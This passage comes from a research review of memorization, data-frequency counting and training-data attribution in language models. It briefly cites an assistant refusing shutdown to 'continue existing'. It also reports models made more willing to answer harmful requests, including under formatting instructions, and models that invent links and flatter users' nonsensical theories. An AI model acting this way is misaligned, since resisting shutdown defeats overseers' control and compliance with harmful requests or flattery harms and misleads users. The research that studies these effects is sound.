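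Eichin and colleagues then used these measurements to choose which weights to set to zero. In Pythia 1B, removing 0.02% of the weights made nearly all the sampled sequences impossible to extract, and with scores from later checkpoints, 0.002% was enough. The smaller ablations raised the loss on unmemorized text by less than 0.1. In models of up to 1B parameters, ablating a single attention head also worked. But weights in the input embeddings (the lookup table for tokens) had high scores too, and removing those damaged the model's other predictions as much as its memorization. So a high score doesn't prove that a weight stores the memorized text.

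Other results suggest that memorization is spread widely. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and trained an on–off switch for each head. They aimed to turn off as many heads as possible without worsening the model's predictions on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Pythia 2.8B | Active heads | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | Extractable out of 20,000 |
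|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Chosen heads off | 628 | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Random heads off | 628 | 18.30 | 4,326 |

Using a different benchmark to choose which heads to turn off gave a different set, but turning those heads off still reduced extraction by about two-thirds. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro take this as evidence that no small group of heads is responsible. Their figures for random pruning in GPT-2 XL are identical in two experiments that removed different numbers of heads, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong, but this doesn't affect the Pythia results.

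All of these ablations have the usual problem with exact matching, which is that a model with 95% accuracy per token gets all 32 tokens right only about 19% of the time. A small general disturbance can therefore look like the removal of a memory, especially when the text used to check for damage isn't scored by exact match. Pruning randomly chosen heads in Pythia 2.8B stopped 78% of the sequences from being extractable. A fairer comparison would use unmemorized sequences that the model predicts equally confidently, which Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave for future work.

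Researchers also disagree about which layers matter. Dentan and colleagues link the lower layers to text the model can guess, and attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers to text it recalls. They argue that this explains why some earlier studies pointed to low layers and others to high ones. But Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive sequences, which are among the easiest to guess, and still found the strongest effects in the lower layers. Both could be right, because Dentan and colleagues measured attention patterns in a finished model, while Eichin and colleagues measured the effects of weight updates during training. Eichin and colleagues also found the strongest alignment in MLP blocks, but most of the weights they had to remove were in attention layers, so the parts of a model that learn a passage may not be the parts where ablation most easily disrupts it.

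### Planting text in the training data

In ordinary training data, a passage that appears often may also be simple, old or widely quoted, so researchers can't easily tell which property caused the model to memorize it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) partly avoids this problem by using Pythia's checkpoints to compare sequences the model has already been trained on with ones that come later in training. This method requires no new training, but it can't show what would have happened if a passage had appeared 16 times instead of once.

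In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models specifically for studying memorization. They randomly assigned book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, after deleting 7,540 documents that already contained matching text. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1B and 8B), two amounts of data (100 and 500 billion tokens), and training with or without the planted text. The planted text is at most 0.08% of the data and didn't reduce general performance. Because the number of copies was assigned at random, researchers can attribute systematic differences in memorization to it.

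The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion, even though each planted passage appeared the same number of times in training. Memorization therefore depends on how common a passage is relative to the rest of the data. The 8B models also memorized passages after fewer copies than the 1B models.

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1B models in which the planted text appeared during only part of training. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized it, and earlier checkpoints show that the model had learned some of it and then forgotten it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout training.

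This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Poisson result, because the two studies tested different questions. Over 80% of Pythia 12B's extractable sequences have more than five copies, and many of those copies are probably scattered through training. A passage that appeared early in Pythia's training may therefore have appeared again near the end. Hubble controlled when every copy appeared in training, so it provides much stronger evidence that timing matters. Developers may be able to reduce memorization by putting sensitive text early in training, if it doesn't appear again later.

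*Hubble* also shows how much the extraction test can miss. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on that passage for the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, but exact reproduction didn't increase until 16 copies. How well the model recovered personal details depended heavily on the prompt. Given most of a biography that had appeared 16 times, it could pick out the missing detail almost every time, but it did much worse given only the person's name. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases instead of exact copies, the models could still supply the personal details. A model can therefore reveal private information without reproducing any training passage.

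The planted text also provides a test for methods whose accuracy is otherwise hard to check. One is membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether the model was trained on a given passage. Inference based on the loss on passages from little-known books was barely better than chance for the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens when a passage had appeared once (an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance). The AUC rose to 0.73 for passages that had appeared 16 times and was nearly perfect for those that had appeared 64 times.

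Wei and colleagues also tested three unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model forget particular text. They tried to remove half of the passages that had appeared 256 times and keep the other half, but every method damaged the passages it was supposed to keep. Localization research could use the same design, since removing a component that stores one planted biography should not affect the other biographies.

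### Removing personal data can expose other data

Deleting information from the training data and retraining is usually the safest way to make a model forget it, but Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that this can have side effects. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with email addresses inserted, each appearing once. They gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded every inserted address it produced. After deleting those addresses from the data, they fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the prompts.

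The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but the retrained model produced others that it hadn't before. The prompts stopped extracting addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. Borkar and colleagues repeated the original training five times without deleting anything and found that random variation between runs didn't account for the effect. The newly exposed addresses were already relatively predictable for the first model, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start.

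Adding data can expose addresses too. When Borkar and colleagues increased the number of addresses tenfold, random sampling extracted over seven times as many of the original ones. They also found 177 cases in which an address became extractable only after the model had trained on later text containing similar names. When they removed the later text with matching names and retrained, all but 10 of these cases disappeared. A passage may therefore pass a privacy check at one checkpoint and fail it at the next, even if the model is never trained on that passage again.

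These experiments used fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that the effects are equally large in pretraining. Hubble would suit a pretraining version because it assigns personal details at random. Researchers could retrain a 1B model without some of the planted biographies and check whether it reveals more of the others.

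## Relating model internals to how often something occurs in the training data

The number of times a passage appears in the training data strongly affects whether a model memorizes it. Researchers have also studied whether models process common words and facts differently from rare ones. This requires counting words and facts in datasets of up to several trillion tokens.

### Counting a phrase in trillions of tokens

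Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that counts phrases of any length. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted by the words that start there. For the text "the cat saw the dog", with positions numbered from zero, the array looks like this:

| Position | Text from that position |
|---|---|
| 1 | cat saw the dog |
| 4 | dog |
| 2 | saw the dog |
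| 0 | the cat saw the dog |
| 3 | the dog |

Sorting puts all the matches for a phrase next to each other. To count "the", the engine only has to find the first and last entries that begin with it. It does this by binary search, which halves the remaining list at every step, so about 40 steps are enough for a list of 1.4 trillion entries.

The real index sorts by token number instead of alphabetically. It uses two bytes for each token and five for each position, which comes to about 10 terabytes for RedPajama, a public collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues built that index in two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting a phrase takes about 20 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase has two tokens or a thousand.

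Suppose a researcher wants to know how often RedPajama mentions the University of Washington. infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for a free public version of the engine, uses this query as its example:

1. The researcher sends the text "University of Washington" and the name of the RedPajama index.
2. The service converts the text into three tokens, numbered 3014, 310 and 7660.
3. It finds the first and last entries in the suffix array that begin with those three tokens.
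4. It returns a count of 2,349,754, with a note that the count is exact. The search itself takes 0.73 milliseconds.

The service can also return the matching documents and the tokens that follow the phrase. Liu and colleagues report that "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" appears 42 times in one trillion-token collection, and the next token is always "Approach".

A researcher can count how often two phrases appear near each other by joining them with AND. By default, the service counts only cases where the phrases are within 100 tokens of each other. If either phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the service estimates the count from a random sample of documents. The estimate can wrongly be zero for pairs of common words, such as "birds" and "oil". The count for "Poland AND Warsaw" would probably also be an estimate.

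The infini-gram service covers the Pile, Dolma (the data for the first OLMo models) and OLMo 2's training data, among other collections. Ai2's OLMoTrace uses the same kind of index. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) introduces a compressed index that can handle even larger collections and searches raw text instead of tokens. The example queries in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* take more than half a second. In their results, "University of Washington" appears 893,632 times in one 2025 web crawl and 3,202,538 times in another web collection, so a count from one dataset can be a poor estimate of how often a phrase appears in the training data of a model trained on another.

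*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) instead uses one tool to search text collections and another to count what is in them. The search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, so it can quickly find documents that mention both Poland and Warsaw. The counting tool reads through a whole collection and counts things such as duplicates or the most common ten-word phrases. There are too many different phrases to keep in memory, so the tool stores a short numerical code for each one. Two phrases occasionally get the same code, which makes the counts slightly inaccurate.

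Elazar and colleagues found that over 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, partly because its creators deliberately repeated some sources. Researchers should include these copies when counting how often a model read a fact, but not when counting how many different texts mention it.

### Frequency and accuracy

Early studies of frequency looked only at models' answers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J, a 6B model that EleutherAI trained on the Pile. GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, and 24 is the more common number in the Pile. To summarize such differences, Razeghi and colleagues calculated

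performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right, with a gap of 77.6 points. It got 88.2% of the addition problems right, with a gap of 16.8 points. For converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, the gap was still around 40 points with two examples but disappeared with eight.

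Razeghi and colleagues didn't claim that frequency caused the gaps. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easier to multiply, which could explain part of the result. But a model that had fully learned multiplication would not do so much worse when multiplying by 23 than by 24.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied factual questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer (here, Dante and Florence), using software that identifies which person or place a name refers to. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 such documents and over 55% of questions with around 10,000.

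Questions about rare facts could be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also looked at human accuracy on a second set of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They could read the background text while answering, so their accuracy shows that the questions were easy to understand, but not that the facts were easy to remember.

The questions also ranked very similarly by document count across five text collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A researcher could therefore use a public collection to estimate which common trivia facts appear more often than others in a model's undisclosed training data, but not how many times each one appears.

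In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues repeated both kinds of test across model sizes and checkpoints, counting occurrences only in the text each checkpoint had been trained on. A correlation between frequency and accuracy appeared after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but was largely absent from smaller models.

The Pythia paper concludes that the effect of term frequency on accuracy emerges with scale, but the smaller models may just have been too weak to show it. Models below 1 billion parameters rarely answered correctly even with 16 examples in the prompt, and a model that fails on nearly every question can't do much better on questions about common terms. Measuring the probability that small models assign to the correct answer might reveal an effect that accuracy misses.

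### Frequency and linear representations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, connected these counts to models' internals. They studied relations between a subject and an object, such as a musician and an instrument. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to turn its vector for Miles Davis into a prediction of "trumpet". The layers in between perform a complicated nonlinear computation, but for some relations a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

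*o* ≈ *W s* + *b*

Here *s* is the vector at the subject in a middle layer, and *o* is the final vector, which the model uses to predict the next token. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every subject in the relation, so they should also turn Cat Stevens into "guitar". If the same *W* and *b* work for nearly all the subjects, the model has a linear representation of the relation.

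To estimate *W*, Merullo and colleagues took eight examples of the relation and measured how small changes in *s* affected *o*. They averaged these measurements, set *b* to the average remainder, and rescaled *W* because the averaging tends to underestimate its effect. They then used two scores:

- Faithfulness is how often the formula predicts the same token as the model.
- Causality is how often an edit to the subject's vector changes the answer as intended. For example, a researcher uses *W* to calculate a change to the Miles Davis vector that should make the model answer "guitar", then checks whether it does.

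The study relied mainly on causality because a model early in training may predict the same token for every subject, which the formula can easily match.

The study covered 24 factual relations, with about 10,000 different subjects and objects, in GPT-J and in eight checkpoints each of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. For the OLMo models, Merullo and colleagues reconstructed the training batches and counted how often a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence. Searching 2 trillion tokens took about a day on 900 processors. They had no batches for GPT-J, so they counted documents in the Pile that contained both terms. The two methods' counts agreed closely on OLMo's data, although counting by document gave slightly higher numbers because training splits long documents into several sequences.

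In OLMo 7B, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together. It was less closely related to how often the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59) appeared at all. Above a certain average number of co-occurrences, causality was usually over 0.9:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | About 4,000 |

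These are averages for whole relations, so they don't mean that a model needs to see each fact 1,000 times. Larger models may need fewer examples, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish this. They also counted co-occurrences differently for GPT-J, which was trained on different data from the OLMo models.

The checkpoints strengthen the result because relations with enough co-occurrences already had high causality after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way to the last checkpoint. The amount of training alone therefore can't explain why only some relations become linear.

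A model can also recall facts that it doesn't represent linearly. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for this relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data just 21 times on average. How the model produces these answers is still unknown.

### Estimating unknown frequencies

If frequency affects how linear a relation is, researchers might be able to use linearity to estimate frequencies in a model's undisclosed training data. Merullo and colleagues tested this by fitting a statistical model to OLMo 7B's scores and using it to predict how often terms appeared in GPT-J's training data. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true number.

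| Information used | Object counts correct | Co-occurrence counts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-representation scores | 65% | 76% |
| Only the model's answers and their probabilities | 42% | 66% |
| Always guessing the average | 31% | 57% |

The internal scores helped most with object counts. The co-occurrence counts are close together, so guessing the average already does fairly well. In the opposite direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, the internal scores gave 49% for objects and 68% for co-occurrences. The 68% is almost the same as guessing the average.

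Individual estimates can be very poor. For "Princess Diana", the true count was 27,094, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The method also adjusts for the total number of training tokens, which the developer of a closed dataset may not disclose. It could give a rough idea of whether a model trained on much text about a topic, but it isn't reliable for counting a particular name.

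### Do rare words use a different circuit?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether a model does the same task differently for common and rare words. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should then predict the target, which mainly requires the kind of copying that induction heads do.

Four conditions each used prompts with words from a different frequency band, based on counts in the Pile, and a fifth mixed the bands. For each condition, the study extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters, for 75 circuits in total. The extraction method, ACDC, tests the connections between components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the model's output.

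In all but the smallest model, circuits for rarer words were larger, and circuits from the same frequency band had slightly more connections in common than circuits from different bands. But in Pythia 1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared only about 38% of their combined connections, compared with 37% for circuits from different bands, so most of the variation came from the extraction method.

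Further tests suggest that the circuits do the same thing. Connections found for only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on their own. When the model's internal vector at the end of one prompt was replaced with the vector from another, models with 160M parameters or more gave the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

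One result seems to point the other way. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

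To check whether its tests could detect a real difference, the study also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer. In these models, connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

Measured with the logit lens, the model's predictions settled earlier for common words (61–72% of the way through the layers) than for rarer ones (78–90%). The cause of this difference is unknown.

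These results don't contradict those of Merullo and colleagues. A model can copy a word it knows little about, but it can only recall a fact it learned in training, so frequency probably matters more for recall. The study also didn't examine individual features inside components, which could still differ between rare and common words. Every word it used has its own token in Pythia's vocabulary, so even the rarer ones are fairly common.

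### Problems with counting, and controls for them

Counting a string gives a rough measure of how often an idea appears in the training data. "Washington" can mean a person, a state or a city, and a text can describe a historian's work without using the word "historian". Software that identifies what each name refers to helps with ambiguous names, but it makes mistakes. A document can also mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents that their method had selected, 33% contained enough information to answer the associated question, 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none. Researchers can run a similar check on their own counts before relying on them.

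Counting several phrasings of an idea can catch more of the relevant text, but some ideas have too many phrasings to list. Merullo and colleagues tested eight everyday relations, such as the one between "researching history" and "historian", and found a correlation of only 0.42 between co-occurrence and causality. They warn that their counts for these relations may miss much of the relevant text.

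Rare words also tend to be longer and are more often capitalized. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* controlled for this by using only lowercase words and giving every frequency band the same mix of word lengths, which left 703 words in each of the four main bands. An even rarer band had only 97 suitable words, so the study had to analyse it separately.

Topic is harder to control for. In the study of linear representations, the common relations included facts about countries, while the rarest included facts about stars, so topic could explain part of the difference. A researcher could reduce this problem by comparing common and rare subjects within one relation, such as the capitals of well-known and little-known countries.

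The strongest test of whether frequency is the cause is to change the training data and retrain the model, since even a well-matched comparison can't prove causation. Kandpal and colleagues did this with a 4.8B model and found that removing the relevant documents lowered accuracy most on questions that originally had many of them. Merullo and colleagues couldn't feasibly retrain their models and make no causal claim.

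Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many times each invented biography appeared in the Hubble models' training data. Researchers could therefore test, without training a new model, whether relations between the invented people and their personal details become more linear as the number of copies increases. The maximum was 256 copies, well below the averages in the OLMo and GPT-J results, so these models might show only the beginning of the effect.

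## Finding the training examples behind a behaviour

Counts can show that many training documents mention Poland and Warsaw together, but not which of those documents led a model to answer "Warsaw". Tracing a behaviour to particular examples is called training-data attribution. Researchers use the term for searching for training text that matches the output, estimating which examples changed the weights in ways that made the output more likely, and training another model without particular examples to see what changes. These methods can give different results. A document may contain the model's exact words but have had almost no effect on the output, because thousands of other documents contained the same information.

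### Matching text with OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares a model's reply with all of its training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, this means 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The tool works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't start or end in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or line break.
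2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. The tool multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest results, which favours long stretches and rare words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
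5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula based on the words they share with the prompt and reply.

Trying every possible stretch in step 1 would be slow, so OLMoTrace uses infini-gram's sorted index of the data. It takes the whole reply from a given word onwards and finds where that text would go in the index. The full text is almost never in the data, but one of its two neighbours in the index has the longest matching opening. If the data contained only "the cat saw the dog", a reply beginning "the cat ran" would go just before that sentence, and the match would be "the cat". The first three steps took about 4.5 seconds for replies averaging 458 tokens.

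In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found web pages containing the same words. This helps a user check the claim, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the pages as a cause of the output. The model could have learned the fact from pages that word it differently, and would probably have written the same sentence if the ten displayed pages had been missing from the training data.

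The true source may also contain no long match for the output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that many files share. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method at ranking the true source highly.

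Matches may also fall in the less interesting part of a reply. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. The decisions are probably much shorter, which would explain some of the difference.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more. In the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse traces the idea to statisticians in the 1970s, who wanted to know whether particular data points had an outsized effect on their results.

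Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss, so that the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out. A researcher now gives one example a small extra weight, ε. The weights start to move in the direction that lowers this example's loss, but the loss on the other data rises and pushes them back. The strength of this resistance depends on the curvature, *H*, which describes how steeply the average loss rises in each direction. The weights settle where the two forces balance:

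*H* × change in weights = −ε × *g*_example

Here *g*_example is the gradient of the example's loss, which gives how that loss changes with each weight. Dividing by the curvature gives the change in the weights. Multiplying that by the gradient of the output, *g*_output, gives the change in the output, such as the log-probability of "Warsaw". Per unit of ε, this is

influence = −*g*_outputᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_example

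A model with only two weights shows why the curvature matters. Let the average loss be 5*w*₁² + ½*w*₂², which is lowest when both weights are zero. The curvature is 10 for *w*₁ and 1 for *w*₂, so the training data holds *w*₁ in place ten times as firmly. Suppose the log-probability of "Warsaw" rises by 2 for each unit of *w*₁ and by 1 for each unit of *w*₂. Here are three training examples:

| Example | Gradient of its loss | Score without curvature | Influence |
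|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 0) | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | (0, −2) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (−2, 1) | 3 | −0.6 |

For C, the influence is −(2 × −2/10 + 1 × 1/1) = −0.6. Without the divisions by 10 and 1, which account for curvature, it would be 3. B helps most and C makes "Warsaw" less likely, but ignoring curvature makes A look the most helpful and C look helpful. C has a harmful influence because the other data strongly limits its helpful push on *w*₁ but barely limits its harmful push on *w*₂.

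Retraining this model gives the same answer. If C's loss is linear and C gets an extra weight of 0.01, the new minimum is at *w*₁ = 0.002 and *w*₂ = −0.01. The log-probability changes by 2 × 0.002 − 0.01 = −0.006, which is exactly 0.01 times the influence.

The assumptions behind this calculation don't hold for real models. Training usually stops before a minimum, and some directions have almost no curvature, so dividing by the curvature gives huge or meaningless numbers. Barez and colleagues explain that newer versions use an approximation of the curvature that is never negative and add a small constant to it. These versions estimate what would happen if the weights had to stay close to their current values and the predictions on other data had to stay nearly unchanged, which is a narrower question than what would happen in a new training run.

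### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 7 billion weights, the full curvature table would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. A method called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's table from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million.

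TracIn avoids curvature by using checkpoints. One training step on an example lowers the loss on a test text by roughly the learning rate, η, times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up this quantity over the saved checkpoints:

TracIn score = Σ_t η_t (*g*_test · *g*_example)

Each term is like the "score without curvature" in the table, multiplied by the learning rate. TracIn can detect an example that mattered early in training, but it doesn't directly account for later data undoing that example's effect. It is also less accurate when the checkpoints are far apart. Researchers can use it to study pretraining in Pythia or OLMo, but not in open-weight models such as Llama or Gemma.

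*TRAK* (2023) estimates how each training example's presence affects a model's output. It takes less compute than the method it replaces, which trains many models on random subsets of the data. TRAK treats a trained model as approximately linear, compresses the gradients with random projections, and averages the scores over a few trained models. According to Barez and colleagues, the two methods are comparable in quality.

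### From shared words to shared themes

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied EK-FAC to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier applications was an image model with 300 million parameters.

In the best-known example from Grosse and colleagues, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and writes that it would like to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short phrases with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. The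 researchers found that larger models typically generalized at a more abstract level.

They also found that influence was spread over many sequences, which suggests that typical outputs aren't copied from a handful of documents. Influence fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order. A sentence that puts "Warsaw" before "the capital of Poland" might therefore have little influence on a model completing "The capital of Poland is".

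The study searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and considered only the weights in MLP blocks. It also calculated influence for pretrained models, although the shutdown reply came from a fine-tuned assistant. Outside researchers couldn't rerun it because the models and data were private.

Later work addressed some of these limits. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extended the method to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. In a small test model, attention weights were 25% of the weights analysed but contributed only 14.5% of the influence, which partly supports the decision to study MLP blocks alone. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compared simple mathematical reasoning with factual questions in models of 7 and 35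 billion parameters. The models drew on a broader range of documents for reasoning than for factual questions, and text showing how to solve a type of problem was especially important.

### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

Scores for individual documents are noisy, so Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues at Georgia Tech averaged them over broad categories in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026). They studied Olmo 3 7B on four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of social science and of STEM subjects.

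The team sorted the web pages and PDFs in Olmo 3's pretraining data by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 categories. It sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, 5.68 million in total. It then compared the documents' gradients with those of the test questions, using TrackStar, a method from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024). The document gradients came from the base model and the question gradients from the Instruct model, which follows the test format more reliably.

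Across the 576 categories, SocialIQA scores correlated only weakly with scores on the other three tests (0.06 to 0.22), which correlated strongly with each other (0.76 to 0.86). Social-science knowledge therefore looked more like scientific reasoning than like social reasoning. Technical documentation was the most helpful format for the other three tests, while literature, social life and customer support helped only on SocialIQA. The top category for SocialIQA was customer-support text about literature, at 16 standard deviations above average. These documents are short and conversational, and often use "I" and "you".

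The scores are averages per document, so a category can rank first even if it made up a tiny part of training. The largest category in the full data is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. The categories also leave out the separate collections of code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles, which may matter more for the scientific tests.

To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to make the base model forget the most influential documents within a topic, and compared this with forgetting random documents from the same topic. The project's website, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the typical difference over 72 such comparisons per test:

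| Test | Extra accuracy lost by forgetting influential documents |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 percentage points |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 |

Only the SocialIQA result clearly supports the scores. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* presents this test as a way to find out whether the model would get worse if the researchers deleted the data. But unlearning changes a finished model, so it can't show what would have happened without the documents. The test is also partly circular, because the researchers chose documents whose gradients aligned with those of the test questions, and unlearning pushes the weights against the documents' gradients. Some loss of accuracy would be likely even if these documents had taught the model nothing in pretraining.

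### Unwanted effects of preference data

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what preference data would teach a model before training on it. The team, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the preference pairs in Ai2's Dolci data. The main version of the method works as follows:

1. Run a sparse autoencoder on both replies in every pair and record which features are active.
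2. Group features that tend to be active together, and group pairs whose replies involve similar features.
3. In each group of pairs, measure how much more often a group of features appears in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones. Subtract the same measure for the rest of the data, since preferred replies may activate more features just because they are longer.
4. Predict that preference training will make features with a positive result more common and those with a negative result rarer.

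Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's post-training data and compared its replies before and after the preference stage. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9). A second version that looked for effects on particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. Many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for other prompts.

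The method uncovered pairs in which the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. After preference training, the model was easier to persuade to answer such requests. It also invented web links on sensitive subjects and praised users for nonsensical physics theories. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes another group of pairs, which rewarded fan fiction about characters whose gas kills the fish in a pond, a behaviour few developers would think to test for.

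Bhalla and colleagues also tried to prevent these effects. Their most reliable method for keeping the model's safeguards was to change the reward used in training:

new reward = old reward − λ × score for the unwanted feature

A larger λ penalizes the feature more, and reversing the sign encourages a wanted feature, such as refusing harmful requests. In tests on four models, including Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B, reversing the sign generally increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the accuracy gained from preference training. Behaviours limited to particular prompts were harder to remove. Of the four targeted for reduction, only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount.

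Goodfire's Leon Bergen told Ai2 that the open pipeline let the team change one component and compare the result with official Olmo checkpoints. Researchers could run the same prediction on any public preference dataset, but they need the developer's checkpoints to check how that dataset changed a released model.

### Changing the data and training again

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and their co-authors directly tested the effect of different training data by repeating the end of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They changed the last 21 billion tokens for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Only for the 1.4B model did they also run a longer version, which changed the last 63 billion tokens.

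The experiment changed pronouns throughout the late training text, so it can't show which documents caused the drop in measured gender bias. It also can't show what the same change would have done at the start of training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9B models from scratch, with and without filtering text on hazardous topics out of the pretraining data. The filtered models knew much less about those topics, with little loss of general ability, and they were slow to regain the knowledge when later trained on such text. They could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. The comparison shows that the removed text as a whole was responsible for much of the knowledge, but not what any single document contributed. The Hubble models provide better evidence about individual passages because their designers randomly assigned the number of copies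 of each passage.

### How far attribution scores agree with retraining

Grosse and colleagues warned that influence functions poorly match the effect of retraining a neural network. They expected the method to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. A practical test is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random examples.

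In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found training examples behind a behaviour of OLMo 2 7B. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. They calculated the average difference between the activations for complying and refusing replies, then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activations between each pair's two replies matched that average.

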